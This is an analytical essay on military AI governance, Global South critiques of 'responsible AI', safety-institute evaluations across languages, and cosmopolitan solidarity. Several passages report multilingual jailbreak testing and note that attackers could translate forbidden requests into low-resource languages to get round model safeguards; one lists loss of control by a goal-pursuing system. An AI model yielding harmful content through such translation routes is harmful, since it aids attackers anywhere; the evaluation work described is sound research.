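The United States unveiled its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 at the first international summit on military AI, held in The Hague. States that endorse it accept that their military use of AI must comply with international law and stay within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The text printed in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute, adds that military use should "minimize unintended bias and accidents". American officials revised the declaration that November. The South China Morning Post counted ten measures, including legal reviews, testing, training for operators and a way to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. The revision dropped the February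 version's call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

*U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Pentagon news report, says 47 states had endorsed the measures by November 2023. A year later, the State Department's list had reached 58. Many of these states are American allies, but CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) also names Libya and the Dominican Republic as endorsers. China, Russia and India did not endorse the measures.

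The Hague summit began a separate process, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), founded by the Netherlands and South Korea. The summit produced a short Call to Action, which over 50 states endorsed, according to Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). They included the United States and China. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, governments agreed a longer Blueprint for Action, with 20 clauses on the effects of military AI, its responsible use and its future governance. Soliman's *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (2025) reports that more than 90 countries attended and 61 endorsed the Blueprint. China did not, and India endorsed neither text. Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the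 outcome, and that the United States and China both declined.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. The states in favour affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views. A follow-up resolution in late 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

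The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the 2024 UN resolution, so moving to the UN did not bring in new lead authors, but it gave every member state a vote and the right to propose amendments. At REAIM, the host government drafts the text, and a state that dislikes the result can only decline to endorse it. The UN text won by far the most support but required the least of states. None of the three processes has produced a binding rule on what armies may do with AI.

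### What states told UNIDIR

UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN that depends on voluntary funding. It helped run five regional consultations in the first half of 2024 and five more between May and December 2025. Each series preceded a REAIM summit. Government representatives compared national policies and discussed risks and international law. In 2024, a day of forecasting exercises preceded four of the meetings. In 2025, each meeting included a tabletop exercise in which participants bought an AI system for a fictional army, used it and dealt with an accident. Researchers and regional bodies also attended, and UNIDIR gave companies and civil society groups a larger role in 2025.

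| Region | Meetings | What its states stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | Singapore 2024, Seoul 2025 | Security at sea, misuse by "malicious" actors, testing imported systems in local conditions |
| Middle East and neighbouring regions | Istanbul 2024, Islamabad 2025 | Holding armed groups and foreign suppliers to account; in 2025, escalation between nuclear-armed states |
| Africa | Nairobi 2024 and 2025 | Armed groups acquiring AI, human rights, local context, a common African position |
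| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago 2024, New York 2025 | Organised crime, human rights law, preventing harm |
| Europe and North America | Online 2024, Geneva 2025 | Compliance with law, and whether new rules should be binding |

The evidence has limits. The summit organisers convened the meetings, and South Korea and Spain paid for the 2025 study. Some participants wanted to know how the hosts chose whom to invite. Yasmin Afina, who attended all ten meetings and wrote both reports, usually attributes a view to "a number of states", so readers cannot tell how many governments held it. The reports are still the fullest record of what Southern governments say about military AI when consulted.

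In 2024 the participants reached no consensus on what "responsible" means, and by the following year they disagreed more sharply. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that some states, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, welcome AI for logistics, disaster relief and protecting civilians but object to treating greater lethality as an "opportunity", which they think contradicts the idea of responsibility. Other governments replied that adopting military AI within the law is the responsible course, given how wars are now fought.

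### Disagreements within the South

Southern governments disagreed with one another about several other matters. In Latin America, Afina found that Brazil, Chile and Mexico put legal requirements and technical solutions first, while Costa Rica, which has no army, put more weight on the political process and new norms. A third group wanted regulation but feared that outright bans would hinder their fight against armed groups already using AI. Some Asian states wanted to prohibit highly destructive uses, while others preferred to judge case by case. Some African states thought AI in nuclear command systems was an existential danger that deserved priority, and others thought it had little to do with Africa.

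Regions also differed over nuclear weapons. Several Latin American and Caribbean states disliked the Blueprint's reference to them, fearing that rules for controlling nuclear weapons would make them seem legitimate. Most of the region has long campaigned for their abolition. Participants at Islamabad worried that AI could speed up a conventional war in South Asia until it turned nuclear, and they wanted confidence-building measures between rivals. Southern states would therefore find it hard to agree on a single position on "responsible" nuclear language.

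States that had not endorsed the REAIM texts often gave practical reasons. Some first saw the text at the summit, too late to get clearance from several ministries at home. Others had no national policy on military AI to check it against, or had trouble with visas and with working in English. Some saw the process as Western-led and suspected double standards. Afina stresses that many governments that did not endorse the Blueprint still attend the consultations. A state's failure to endorse is therefore weak evidence that it opposes restraint, and it would be unfair to treat these states as irresponsible.

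### The charge against the label

Critics of the word "responsible" make an argument with three premises:

1. The states that define responsible military AI also build and use it.
2. They define it in new terms that can loosen existing law.
3. The resulting harm falls largely on people in the Global South.

If all three hold, the label allows powerful states to approve their own conduct while other people bear the cost.

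The "responsible" label works differently from the nuclear treaty's categories. Any state can endorse the American declaration, and Libya did so without passing an inspection. Endorsing it also gives a state no right to buy weapons that others are refused. This counts against the idea that the declaration itself ranks states by standing, though it also makes the word "responsible" less informative. The more plausible complaint is about who has power over the rules.

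### Who builds and uses military AI

The United States fits the charge best. It wrote the declaration, has one of the world's most advanced armed forces and already had its own directive on autonomy in weapons. Kgomosotho (2025) argues more generally in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* that the new vocabulary comes from the powerful states that lead in military AI and also set the agenda for governing it.

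But many countries outside that group build or use military AI. Türkiye's Baykar had signed agreements to export its Bayraktar TB2 drone to 35 countries by the end of 2024, and the company accounted for $1.8 billion of Turkish defence exports that year. Pilots fly the TB2 remotely, although it can perform some functions on its own, so Soliman overstates its autonomy by calling it an autonomous system. Iran and China also sell drones. In 2023, India used over 140 AI-based surveillance systems to monitor its borders with China and Pakistan. Some African navies use AI to track pirates.

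So other states share the drafters' interest in these weapons. India or Türkiye would also have reason to write a permissive definition of responsibility, and the objection to self-approval would apply equally to a text from either country. The drafters differ from them mainly in having got their wording accepted first.

### Whether new words loosen the law

Keketso Kgomosotho, a technology lawyer affiliated with universities in Vienna and Pretoria, wrote his critique for a commission that the Dutch government launched as part of REAIM. The British foreign ministry funded the series. He begins after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments defended new counter-terrorism practices with terms such as "expanded imminence", which extended the period in which a state could claim self-defence. The use of armed drones introduced "signature strikes", attacks on unidentified people whose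 behaviour fits a pattern. He argues that each term made a disputed practice sound as if existing law already allowed it.

The history he recounts supports a narrower conclusion than his warning. He reports that states remain deeply divided over these terms and that many have rejected them. Governments could use the vocabulary to defend the strikes, but it did not clearly change the law. A state's consent still matters, and new terms alone do not establish it. But the terms can influence what officers and officials regard as normal long before a court considers the matter.

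Kgomosotho applies the same reasoning to "bias mitigation". Human rights treaties require states to eliminate discrimination, while a promise to mitigate bias requires only an effort to reduce it. A government could defend a targeting system that still discriminates by showing that it discriminates less than the previous one. This is a danger when "bias" means treating people worse because of their race or sex. But engineers also use the word for many other errors, such as a camera misreading vehicles in snow, and no law requires engineers to eliminate all of them.

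Global South states have used this wording too. Kgomosotho's own footnotes cite a March 2024 working paper that includes a reference to reducing "unintended bias" in autonomous weapons. Costa Rica, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay wrote it with Austria, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg. These governments were hardly looking for permission to use such weapons, and they evidently thought the phrase could help restrain their use.

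Kgomosotho's more important objection concerns "unintended engagements", the Pentagon's term for force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including excessive collateral damage. He argues that most such events are indiscriminate attacks, which the laws of war forbid completely, so a policy of minimising them concedes that some are acceptable.

This is too broad as a general statement of law. Under the laws of war, the legality of an attack depends largely on where the attacker directed it, what harm the attacker expected and what precautions were feasible. A commander who checks carefully and still mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one has not necessarily launched an indiscriminate attack. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to try to avoid incidental civilian losses and "in any event" to minimise them.

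Kgomosotho replies that the law excuses mistakes a reasonable person could make, but a machine has no judgement that could be reasonable. Suppose tests find that a system misidentifies one civilian lorry in fifty as military. An officer who lets it attack without human approval along a road with 500 civilian lorries can expect it to attack about ten of them. Nobody intends any particular error, but the officer can predict roughly how many there will be, so "unintended" is a misleading word for harm of that kind. A responsible state would have to say what error rate it accepts and why.

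New terms can also make the rules stricter. Civil society groups promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" over weapons, and many states began using it, while others, including the United States, resisted it. Kgomosotho treats the long debate over that phrase as a model of how states should examine new language.

He contrasts the vague word "responsible" with Article 36 of the 1977 protocol, which requires each party to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The contrast is fair, but the United States, India, Türkiye and Israel are not parties to the protocol. They must still follow the customary ban on indiscriminate attacks, but the protocol's duty to review new weapons does not apply to them. A voluntary promise to review the legality of weapons can therefore extend the practice to states outside the protocol.

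### Where the harm falls

Much drone warfare takes place in the South, often with outside help. Soliman writes that foreign powers have helped drones spread in the Horn of Africa and the Sahel. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which can attack without a data link to its operator, but the panel did not establish that the weapon had chosen a human target on its own. Libya endorsed the American declaration in 2023.

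Both Northern and Southern states use military drones, and people in both regions are harmed by them. Russia and Ukraine both use AI-assisted drones, and Ukrainians are among the people most exposed to them. Southern governments also use drones against people in their own countries. In January 2022, an Ethiopian government strike killed more than 50 people at a camp for the displaced in Dedebit, Tigray, and weapon fragments appeared to come from a Turkish-made munition. The strike did not evidently involve AI, but it shows that a government's participation in a conference on military technology may do little for the people its forces endanger.

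The consultations produced better evidence of harm from unequal power between states. Small Caribbean countries have agreed to let larger ones help them fight crime, and these operations often use AI. Afina reports that the intervening states frequently share so little about the technology that the host country cannot hold anyone accountable for it. Participants in the 2025 tabletop exercises warned that if a contract did not settle liability after the sale, a Southern buyer might have no effective way to pursue a foreign supplier when a system failed. They also wanted to know what data the supplier had trained the system on, because a system that works in one country may misread people and places in another. Voluntary principles aimed at armies leave much of this to be settled in the contract.

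### Restraint among the main users

Defenders of the American declaration can argue that its drafters' use of military AI counts in its favour. A promise by the United States not to misuse AI weapons might restrain a very large army, which the same promise from Costa Rica could not do because Costa Rica has no army. Armies are also more likely to accept limits written by people who understand their equipment. CNAS concedes that the text is neither a treaty nor a detailed framework, but sees it as the start of a consensus that could make military AI safer.

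There is some evidence that the REAIM texts have had practical effects. Participants in UNIDIR's 2025 meetings said that the texts had informed national strategies and legal reviews of weapons, and that several African strategies had followed the 2024 consultations. These were governments' own accounts, given at meetings the REAIM organisers had convened. They concern written policies, and Afina does not report any army cancelling a weapon or an attack because of them.

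The defence also depends on the main users taking part. China and Russia never joined the American declaration. The United States endorsed the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024 but not the one of 2026, so a voluntary norm can lose its most important supporter when a government changes its position. Some participants also complained that such texts do not set separate expectations for states that can develop advanced systems and states that cannot. The strongest armies should have the heaviest duties if the purpose is to restrain them.

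### Soliman's case for including other states

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that leaving out the Global South and "middle powers" would make the rules unstable as well as unfair. Countries such as Türkiye, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can now develop, buy or export AI for their armed forces, so rules agreed without them would leave gaps. These countries would also have little reason to defend norms they did not help write. Governments in conflict zones know things that distant drafters may miss, including how outside powers fight through local armies. Soliman therefore wants working groups for these states, funding to help poorer ones take part, and binding commitments.

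His argument is strongest for including the exporters. A rule on drone sales that Türkiye ignored would not restrain one of the largest suppliers, no matter how many European states followed it. The argument gives less reason to include a state like Malawi, which has little military AI to withhold. The better reason to include Malawi is that people should have some say over weapons that others may use near them.

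Including the exporters could also make binding rules harder to agree. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed a separate resolution, led by Austria, on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Soliman names five middle powers that could bridge the great powers and the South: Türkiye, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The resolution only expressed concern and asked for a report, but India voted against it, and Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates abstained. India abstained on a similar resolution a year later. Of the five, only South Korea voted in favour in 2023, and it already helped to run REAIM.

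## Which dangers count as AI safety

The word "safety" is as open to dispute as "responsible", and its definition matters in practice because an evaluation of an AI model starts from a list of harms. For each harm, the organisers find or write test questions, decide what counts as an acceptable answer, and choose people or software to score the answers. If a danger is not on the list, nobody writes questions about it and the results contain no evidence of it. Whoever draws up the list therefore largely decides what evaluators test and whose evidence governments hear.

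### Orembo on the harms that frontier tests miss

Liz Orembo works for the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a model can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon, while deployment risks come from how and where people use it. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of borrowing, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, and a welfare system that offers no appeal.

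Orembo accepts that frontier dangers deserve attention, but objects that the safety institutes measure little else, while many of the harms Africans already suffer come from deployment. A model can pass every frontier test and still do damage in another country, because the courts, clinics and offices around it are different. Common safety measures take local institutions for granted. A company's transparency report, for example, changes little where no journalist will read it and no regulator can act on it. A government that cannot test imported systems also has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, so harms at home go unrecorded and are still not counted as AI safety problems.

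The essay gives examples of these harms but no estimate of their size, which is understandable because they go unmeasured. It is therefore unclear how large they are compared with the harms the institutes study.

### A mistranslation and a cyberattack

Orembo takes one example from the UN's scientific panel, which reported that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Suppose a clinic uses a general-purpose model to translate patient instructions into a language that nobody tested, and the model makes this mistake. Orembo classes language failures as deployment risks. But the model would make the same mistake if someone in London asked for that language, and its developer could find the fault before release with the help of a speaker who knows medical terms. The harm also depends on the clinic, since a pharmacist who reads both languages would probably catch the error.

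Criminals could use a model to break into the computers of a poor state's public hospitals and lock the patient records. This is a standard model risk, and the institutes test for it, but the damage depends heavily on the hospitals. A hospital with recent backups and its own security staff may be working again within a day, while one with old, unpatched software may turn patients away for weeks.

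Both dangers depend on a model's abilities and on local conditions, so "model" and "deployment" describe parts of a risk better than separate kinds of risk. The cases still differ in who can prevent the harm. The clinic can stop using the translator, and its government can forbid such tools until someone has checked them. The hospitals never chose to use AI, so they would be exposed to the cyberattack even if their country governed its own use of AI perfectly. Their government can pay for backups, but only the developer, or the state with authority over the developer, can stop the model from helping the attackers, and nobody can once the model is free to download.

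### How rarely anyone audits systems in use

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) come closest to measuring the deployment side. They define an audit as a structured, independent assessment of a specific system that is in use or close to it. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia, they count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years, although an earlier inventory had documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone. They found no fully published audit of a system in use in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

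The count is uncertain because Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not explain how they searched, and they may have missed audits that a ministry or university published only locally. It also depends on what counts as an audit. They name about six published audits in the strict sense, three of which tested commercial face or speech recognition services in India. They also mention thirteen lighter assessments of their own and more than a dozen by a Chilean university laboratory, which would take the total above twenty-five. Their publisher, the Eticas Foundation, is the non-profit arm of a company that sells audits, so it has an interest in greater demand for them. But even if the true number were three times as high, most of the known systems in Latin America would still be unexamined.

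The paper is more persuasive about what auditors find when they have access. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to identify children in need of protection. The model drew on 280 variables, and the dataset covered 3.9 million children. Officials presented the score as a measure of a child's vulnerability, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a state programme that involved separation from the family. The developers had tested five targets and picked this one because the model predicted it best, so children whom the agency had never noticed were likely to get low scores.

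The developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. This measures how well the model ranks all children, nearly all of whom were never at risk. The state later separated about 3 children in 1,000, and the model caught 73 per cent of them at the threshold that triggered an alert. If those rates held for all 3.9 million children and the system flagged the top 5 per cent, it would flag 195,000 children. It would catch about 8,500 of the 11,700 whom the state later separated and miss the other 3,200. The developers had left out indigenous status to avoid discrimination, but indigenous children still received higher scores than others.

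Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published the company's 2021 audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. The auditors advised hospitals to tell staff that the system underestimated the risk for women aged 18 to 39. In both cases, an outside funder decided whether an audit took place, and no law required anyone to publish the result.

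A frontier evaluation would have caught neither problem, because both systems were narrow statistical tools. Such tools are arguably outside a safety institute's remit. Health regulators, courts and data protection authorities oversee ordinary software in many countries, and an institute that examined every welfare algorithm would have little time left for frontier models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that rich countries have this other oversight and most Southern countries do not. This is a good argument for paying auditors, but the auditors need not work in safety institutes.

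### The institutes' tests in several languages

The network of safety institutes has tested models in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports a joint exercise that Singapore led in early 2025. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The full set of 699 prompts covered five harms: breaches of privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, theft of intellectual property, and jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Some languages had only part of the set. A third model scored the answers, and human annotators then decided whether each one was acceptable.

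On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Both did slightly worse in most languages than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. They did worst on jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese and Korean have far more online text than Kiswahili, so a shortage of training material cannot fully explain these results. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

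The Kenyan team, which wrote the Kiswahili analysis, found English answers to Kiswahili questions, answers that only repeated the question, and refusals that still included some of the harmful instructions. The scoring model marked one refusal as a non-refusal, although it began with the Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't". Overall, the scoring model and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of cases) and Telugu (15 per cent).

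These figures are only indicative. The institutes ran the test once in most languages, with few annotators in each. The Japanese team pointed out that annotators could see which model had written an answer and how the scoring model had rated it, which may have biased their own ratings towards the automated ones.

The list of harms tested matters more to Orembo's argument than the error bars. The institutes had widened the range of languages much more than the range of dangers. The prompts came from collections built by MLCommons (an industry consortium), a Japanese research institute and Meta, and no prompt set checked whether a model could translate a prescription correctly. Some of the translated questions had little to do with the people who speak the language, such as one in Telugu about the family of a man in Yokohama.

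They did somewhat better in July 2025, when they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Kenya, a Southern member, added to the list of dangers by writing ten of these tasks, about 6 per cent, on fraud such as phishing and impersonation. The organisers adapted the rest from existing benchmarks.

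### Who controls the tests

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published records of the network's three joint exercises to establish what each institute did. They distinguish control over a test's design from control over its infrastructure (computers, data, money and access to models). Kenya annotated answers in the second exercise and wrote tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the agent test without leading it, and Kenya's is the only one of them with no record of running a model.

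Poverty does not fully explain this, since Canada also has no record of running a model in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents cannot show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run one. The records do show that automated scoring in the agent test was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools, so the people best placed to notice the errors were absent or could not correct them.

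The same researchers examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa and found that African teams controlled both the design and the infrastructure in only two, one by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI and one by South African universities. More computing power would not always have given African teams control. For example, a team in Barcelona tested software for reading fetal ultrasound scans with images from hospitals in five African countries, and the whole study ran on one consumer graphics card. African clinicians collected the scans but had no role in the design or analysis.

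Safeguards that fail in Southern languages are a problem for rich countries as well. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3 per cent of 375). Software did both the translation and the labelling, and a small model from 2024 is weak evidence about frontier models in 2026. But if the weakness persists in stronger models, testing in Swahili is part of frontier safety too, because an attacker in any country could translate a forbidden request into Swahili and translate the answer back.

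### An African agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative to the institutes' list that keeps the frontier dangers. It adopts the three categories of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs: malicious use, malfunctions, and risks to society as a whole. It then illustrates them with African cases. Ugandan police have used facial recognition cameras, which they claimed helped them track down more than 836 suspects, while activists feared for the government's opponents. In Ghana, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments for its social media accounts around the presidential election, and OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

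Segun and colleagues propose five steps:

1. policy that puts first the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms
2. an African AI safety institute
3. public education about AI
4. an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
5. a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the level of the African Union

Only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured reportedly showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Africa also reportedly has no dedicated AI safety institute. The joint-test reports describe Kenya's team as one, but it evidently got that label before Kenya had built much of an institution.

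The language tests would address the clinic's problem directly. The institute is harder to design. Orembo also wants a regional institute, working through the African Union, because few of Africa's 54 countries could afford their own. But it would answer to governments that own some of the systems it most needs to examine, such as police cameras in Kampala. Orembo wants civil society groups to be an integral part of it, which would help if they could publish findings without a government's permission.

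### Are some dangers already existential?

Singh and Vale make a more radical claim in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group. They argue that Southern populations already face dangers "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to a takeover by superintelligent machines. Writers on existential risk usually mean the end of humanity or the permanent loss of its prospects. Singh and Vale reply that a catastrophe can also build up slowly, and that a threat's deadliness depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are. Colonial history left Southern populations more vulnerable, and Singh and Vale argue that Northern companies and armies now make them more exposed.

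Singh and Vale are right about vulnerability in general, since a rise in sea level that a large country could survive might end an atoll state. But their own examples are autonomous weapons, the loss of call-centre work in countries such as the Philippines, the mining that AI requires and the electronic waste it produces. These can kill people or ruin livelihoods, but the essay does not show that any of them threatens the survival of a whole population. They also cannot equal human extinction in magnitude, because extinction would include everyone in the South. Singh and Vale could drop the comparison with extinction and keep a stronger claim, that harm happening now deserves priority over harm that may never come.

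Their use of the word "existential" is an example of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The word may win attention, but it could also harm the people it is supposed to help, because exceptional measures are mostly available to powerful states. The American order of June 2026 that cut off all foreign users of Anthropic's newest models was such a measure.

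### The case for caring about frontier risks

Singh and Vale conclude that talk of a distant AI apocalypse distracts from the South's real hazards. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They define highly capable AI as systems that match or outperform people at a wide range of economically useful tasks, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They leave China and Singapore out of the Global South.

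Abungu and colleagues set out six dangers and connect most of them to a weakness that many Southern countries already have.

- **Lost income.** Many poor countries compete through cheap labour. Companies could automate the computer and telephone work they now send abroad, and later factory work as well.
- **Worse wars.** Foreign powers could pass advanced weapons to the sides in civil wars, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have allegedly done with drones and other arms in Sudan. Attackers could also automate the search for software flaws and destroy critical infrastructure.
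- **Lasting dictatorship.** AI agents could watch dissidents constantly and cheaply, in countries where courts and privacy laws are often too weak to stop it.
- **Manipulation.** People in several large developing countries trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and may be easier to mislead.
- **Cultural subordination.** Developers train models mostly on Western material and correct them with Western judgements, and businesses and governments everywhere may come to depend on the result.
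- **Loss of control.** A system that pursues goals its makers did not intend could cause mass death, possibly human extinction.

Abungu and colleagues add that Southern governments could do little about these dangers at home. People can get round a national ban on a model they reach over the internet, and the data centres that run it may be abroad. Governments therefore have to influence development while it is still going on. The paper suggests expert study groups specifically on highly capable AI, national policies that address it, and coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states.

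The warning about cyberattacks has held up best. It was largely a forecast in December 2024, but by mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos was finding software flaws on a large scale. Hospitals in poor states run software with the same kinds of flaws, and their staff may be slower to fix them.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. The evidence on trust includes a survey in which Brazil, China, India and South Africa scored higher than richer countries. But the paper excludes China from the South, and the remaining three countries are a narrow basis for a claim about more than 130. The claim that the South faces greater danger also fails for extinction, which would kill everyone. In that case, Abungu and colleagues argue that mass deaths in the South would be especially unfair if they came from technology that Northern countries had built mainly for their own benefit.

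Much of the list also overlaps with Orembo's concerns. Unemployment, surveillance and cultural pressure depend on how people use AI, so testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would not measure them. Abungu and colleagues therefore do not justify the institutes' present choice of tests, but they do give a strong reason not to turn away from frontier AI, because Southern governments would then give up influence over dangers they cannot keep out. This caution applies least to Orembo and to Segun and colleagues, who propose adding dangers to the list, not removing any. Abungu also co-wrote the African agenda.

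### Competition for money, staff and attention

Singh and Vale argue that a Northern agenda shapes how researchers spend limited funds. They give no figures, but those available suggest that audits and frontier tests draw mostly on different budgets. Governments fund the safety institutes, whose average budget Galdon Clavell and Magaard put at $10 million. Money for auditing systems in use would more naturally come from the budgets that pay for those systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions, and know of none that requires an independent evaluation as a condition of its grants. One per cent of that funding would be $3.5 million to $6 million a year. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, less than 0.5 per cent of it for oversight. An auditor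 in Brazil therefore competes for money mainly with new AI systems, and hardly at all with a British institute's tests for biological weapons. Foundations are a partial exception, since the same foundation can fund either kind of work.

Staffing is a more serious constraint. The contributor lists of the two later joint tests appear to include about a dozen people from Singapore and four from Kenya, the same four both times. Kenya's team translated and annotated prompts, wrote tasks and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. If four people are most of a country's evaluators, a month spent on frontier cyberattacks leaves them less time to work on credit scoring. The Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation could ease the shortage if its members share evaluators and test materials.

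Attention is also scarce, especially among ministers who, as Abungu and colleagues point out, already have to deal with poverty and armed conflict. But some of the work serves both agendas. Most of the effort in a language test goes into finding fluent speakers, translating the prompts and checking the answers. Kiswahili speakers who already do this work for jailbreaking tests could check a set of prescriptions in the same exercise, with little extra effort.

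## Cosmopolitan solidarity and its critics

Cosmopolitan solidarity is the idea that people everywhere owe one another support as members of one human community, not only as fellow citizens. Officials acting on it would pay for safety tests in Kiswahili because they think they owe something to the people who speak it, rather than out of kindness or self-interest. If this idea guides AI safety institutions, it matters less that a few rich states run them, since those states would be acting for everyone. Critics answer that powerful states have claimed to act for humanity before, and that the claim made their power harder to question.

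### What solidarity is

The word "solidarity" comes from the Roman law of debts, under which a creditor could sometimes demand the whole sum from any one of several debtors. It gained a political meaning only after the French Revolution, at first as another word for fraternity. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas told this history in a 2013 lecture, and EU Reporter's *Democracy, Solidarity and the European Crisis* prints long extracts from it. Industrial workers in the nineteenth century competed with one another for jobs, and their organisations appealed to solidarity to persuade them to stand together anyway.

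Habermas distinguishes solidarity from charity. In the speech *Why The Necessary Cooperation Does Not Happen* (Social Europe, 2017), he says that people who act in solidarity accept certain disadvantages in their own long-term interest and expect others to do the same in similar situations. *The Lure of Technocracy* (2015) explains this expectation with an example from family life. A man who contacts his cousin after decades of silence and asks for a large sum cannot say that morality obliges her to pay. She has a reason to help only if their relationship lets her count on him in return. Solidarity needs similar trust among members of a political association, but most of them are strangers, so the trust is weaker than in a family and legal institutions have to support it.

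Suppose testers in Britain find that a new model will help attackers shut down hospital computers. Britain could help Malawi for several reasons.

- **Charity.** British officials feel sorry for Malawi's hospitals and send money. Malawi has no claim to it, and Britain can stop at any time.
- **Alliance.** Britain warns the states that have promised to fight beside it. Malawi hears only if it is one of them.
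- **Mutual advantage.** Britain trades the warning for something it wants, such as test data in Chichewa. Either side leaves when the trade stops paying.
- **Solidarity.** Britain warns Malawi even though the details might leak, because both belong to an arrangement in which each warns the other when it can.

Solidarity becomes cosmopolitan when the relevant association is humanity as a whole. Habermas takes this idea from Immanuel Kant. In *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law still have a chance* (2006), he describes Kant's "cosmopolitan condition" as a decisive step beyond a law made only for states. Under cosmopolitan law, individuals have legal standing both as citizens of their own countries and as members of a world society (Habermas, 2005).

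There is no world state, and people across the world do not share the history and political culture that make citizens willing to pay for one another's pensions. In *The Postnational Constellation* (1998), Habermas conceded that solidarity among world citizens would have to rest on human rights alone, and he expected it to appear mainly as shared outrage at atrocities. Such outrage may support a war crimes court, but it is less useful for AI safety because most AI safety work aims to prevent harm that has not happened yet.

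The German sociologist Ulrich Beck thought that fear could unite people where a common culture could not. He wrote in *Risk Society* (1986) that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", and that solidarity could grow out of shared anxiety. In later books he described people who face the same global danger as a community of risk that crosses borders, whether or not they chose to belong to it. Beck recognized that pollution often harms the poor more. He also stressed that those who decide to take a risk are frequently not those who suffer from it, which is a problem for any community based on shared danger.

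### Solidarity and public goods in AI governance

In AI governance, governments and their critics both appeal to humanity in language close to the philosophical phrase "cosmopolitan solidarity", but for quite different purposes. The countries at Bletchley affirmed that AI should be safe "for the good of all". In a report for the AI summits, the youth-led campaign group Encode Justice (2025) asked for a shared endeavour based on "a commitment to global solidarity". Bot Populi's 2026 essay *AI regulation talk* calls for a "geopolitics of universal solidarity" directed largely against American technology companies.

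The most developed version of the idea is that AI safety is a global public good. Something is a public good if nobody can shut others out of it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Ocean fish stocks fail the second condition because they run out. A satellite network fails the first because its owner can lock people out, which makes it what economists call a club good.

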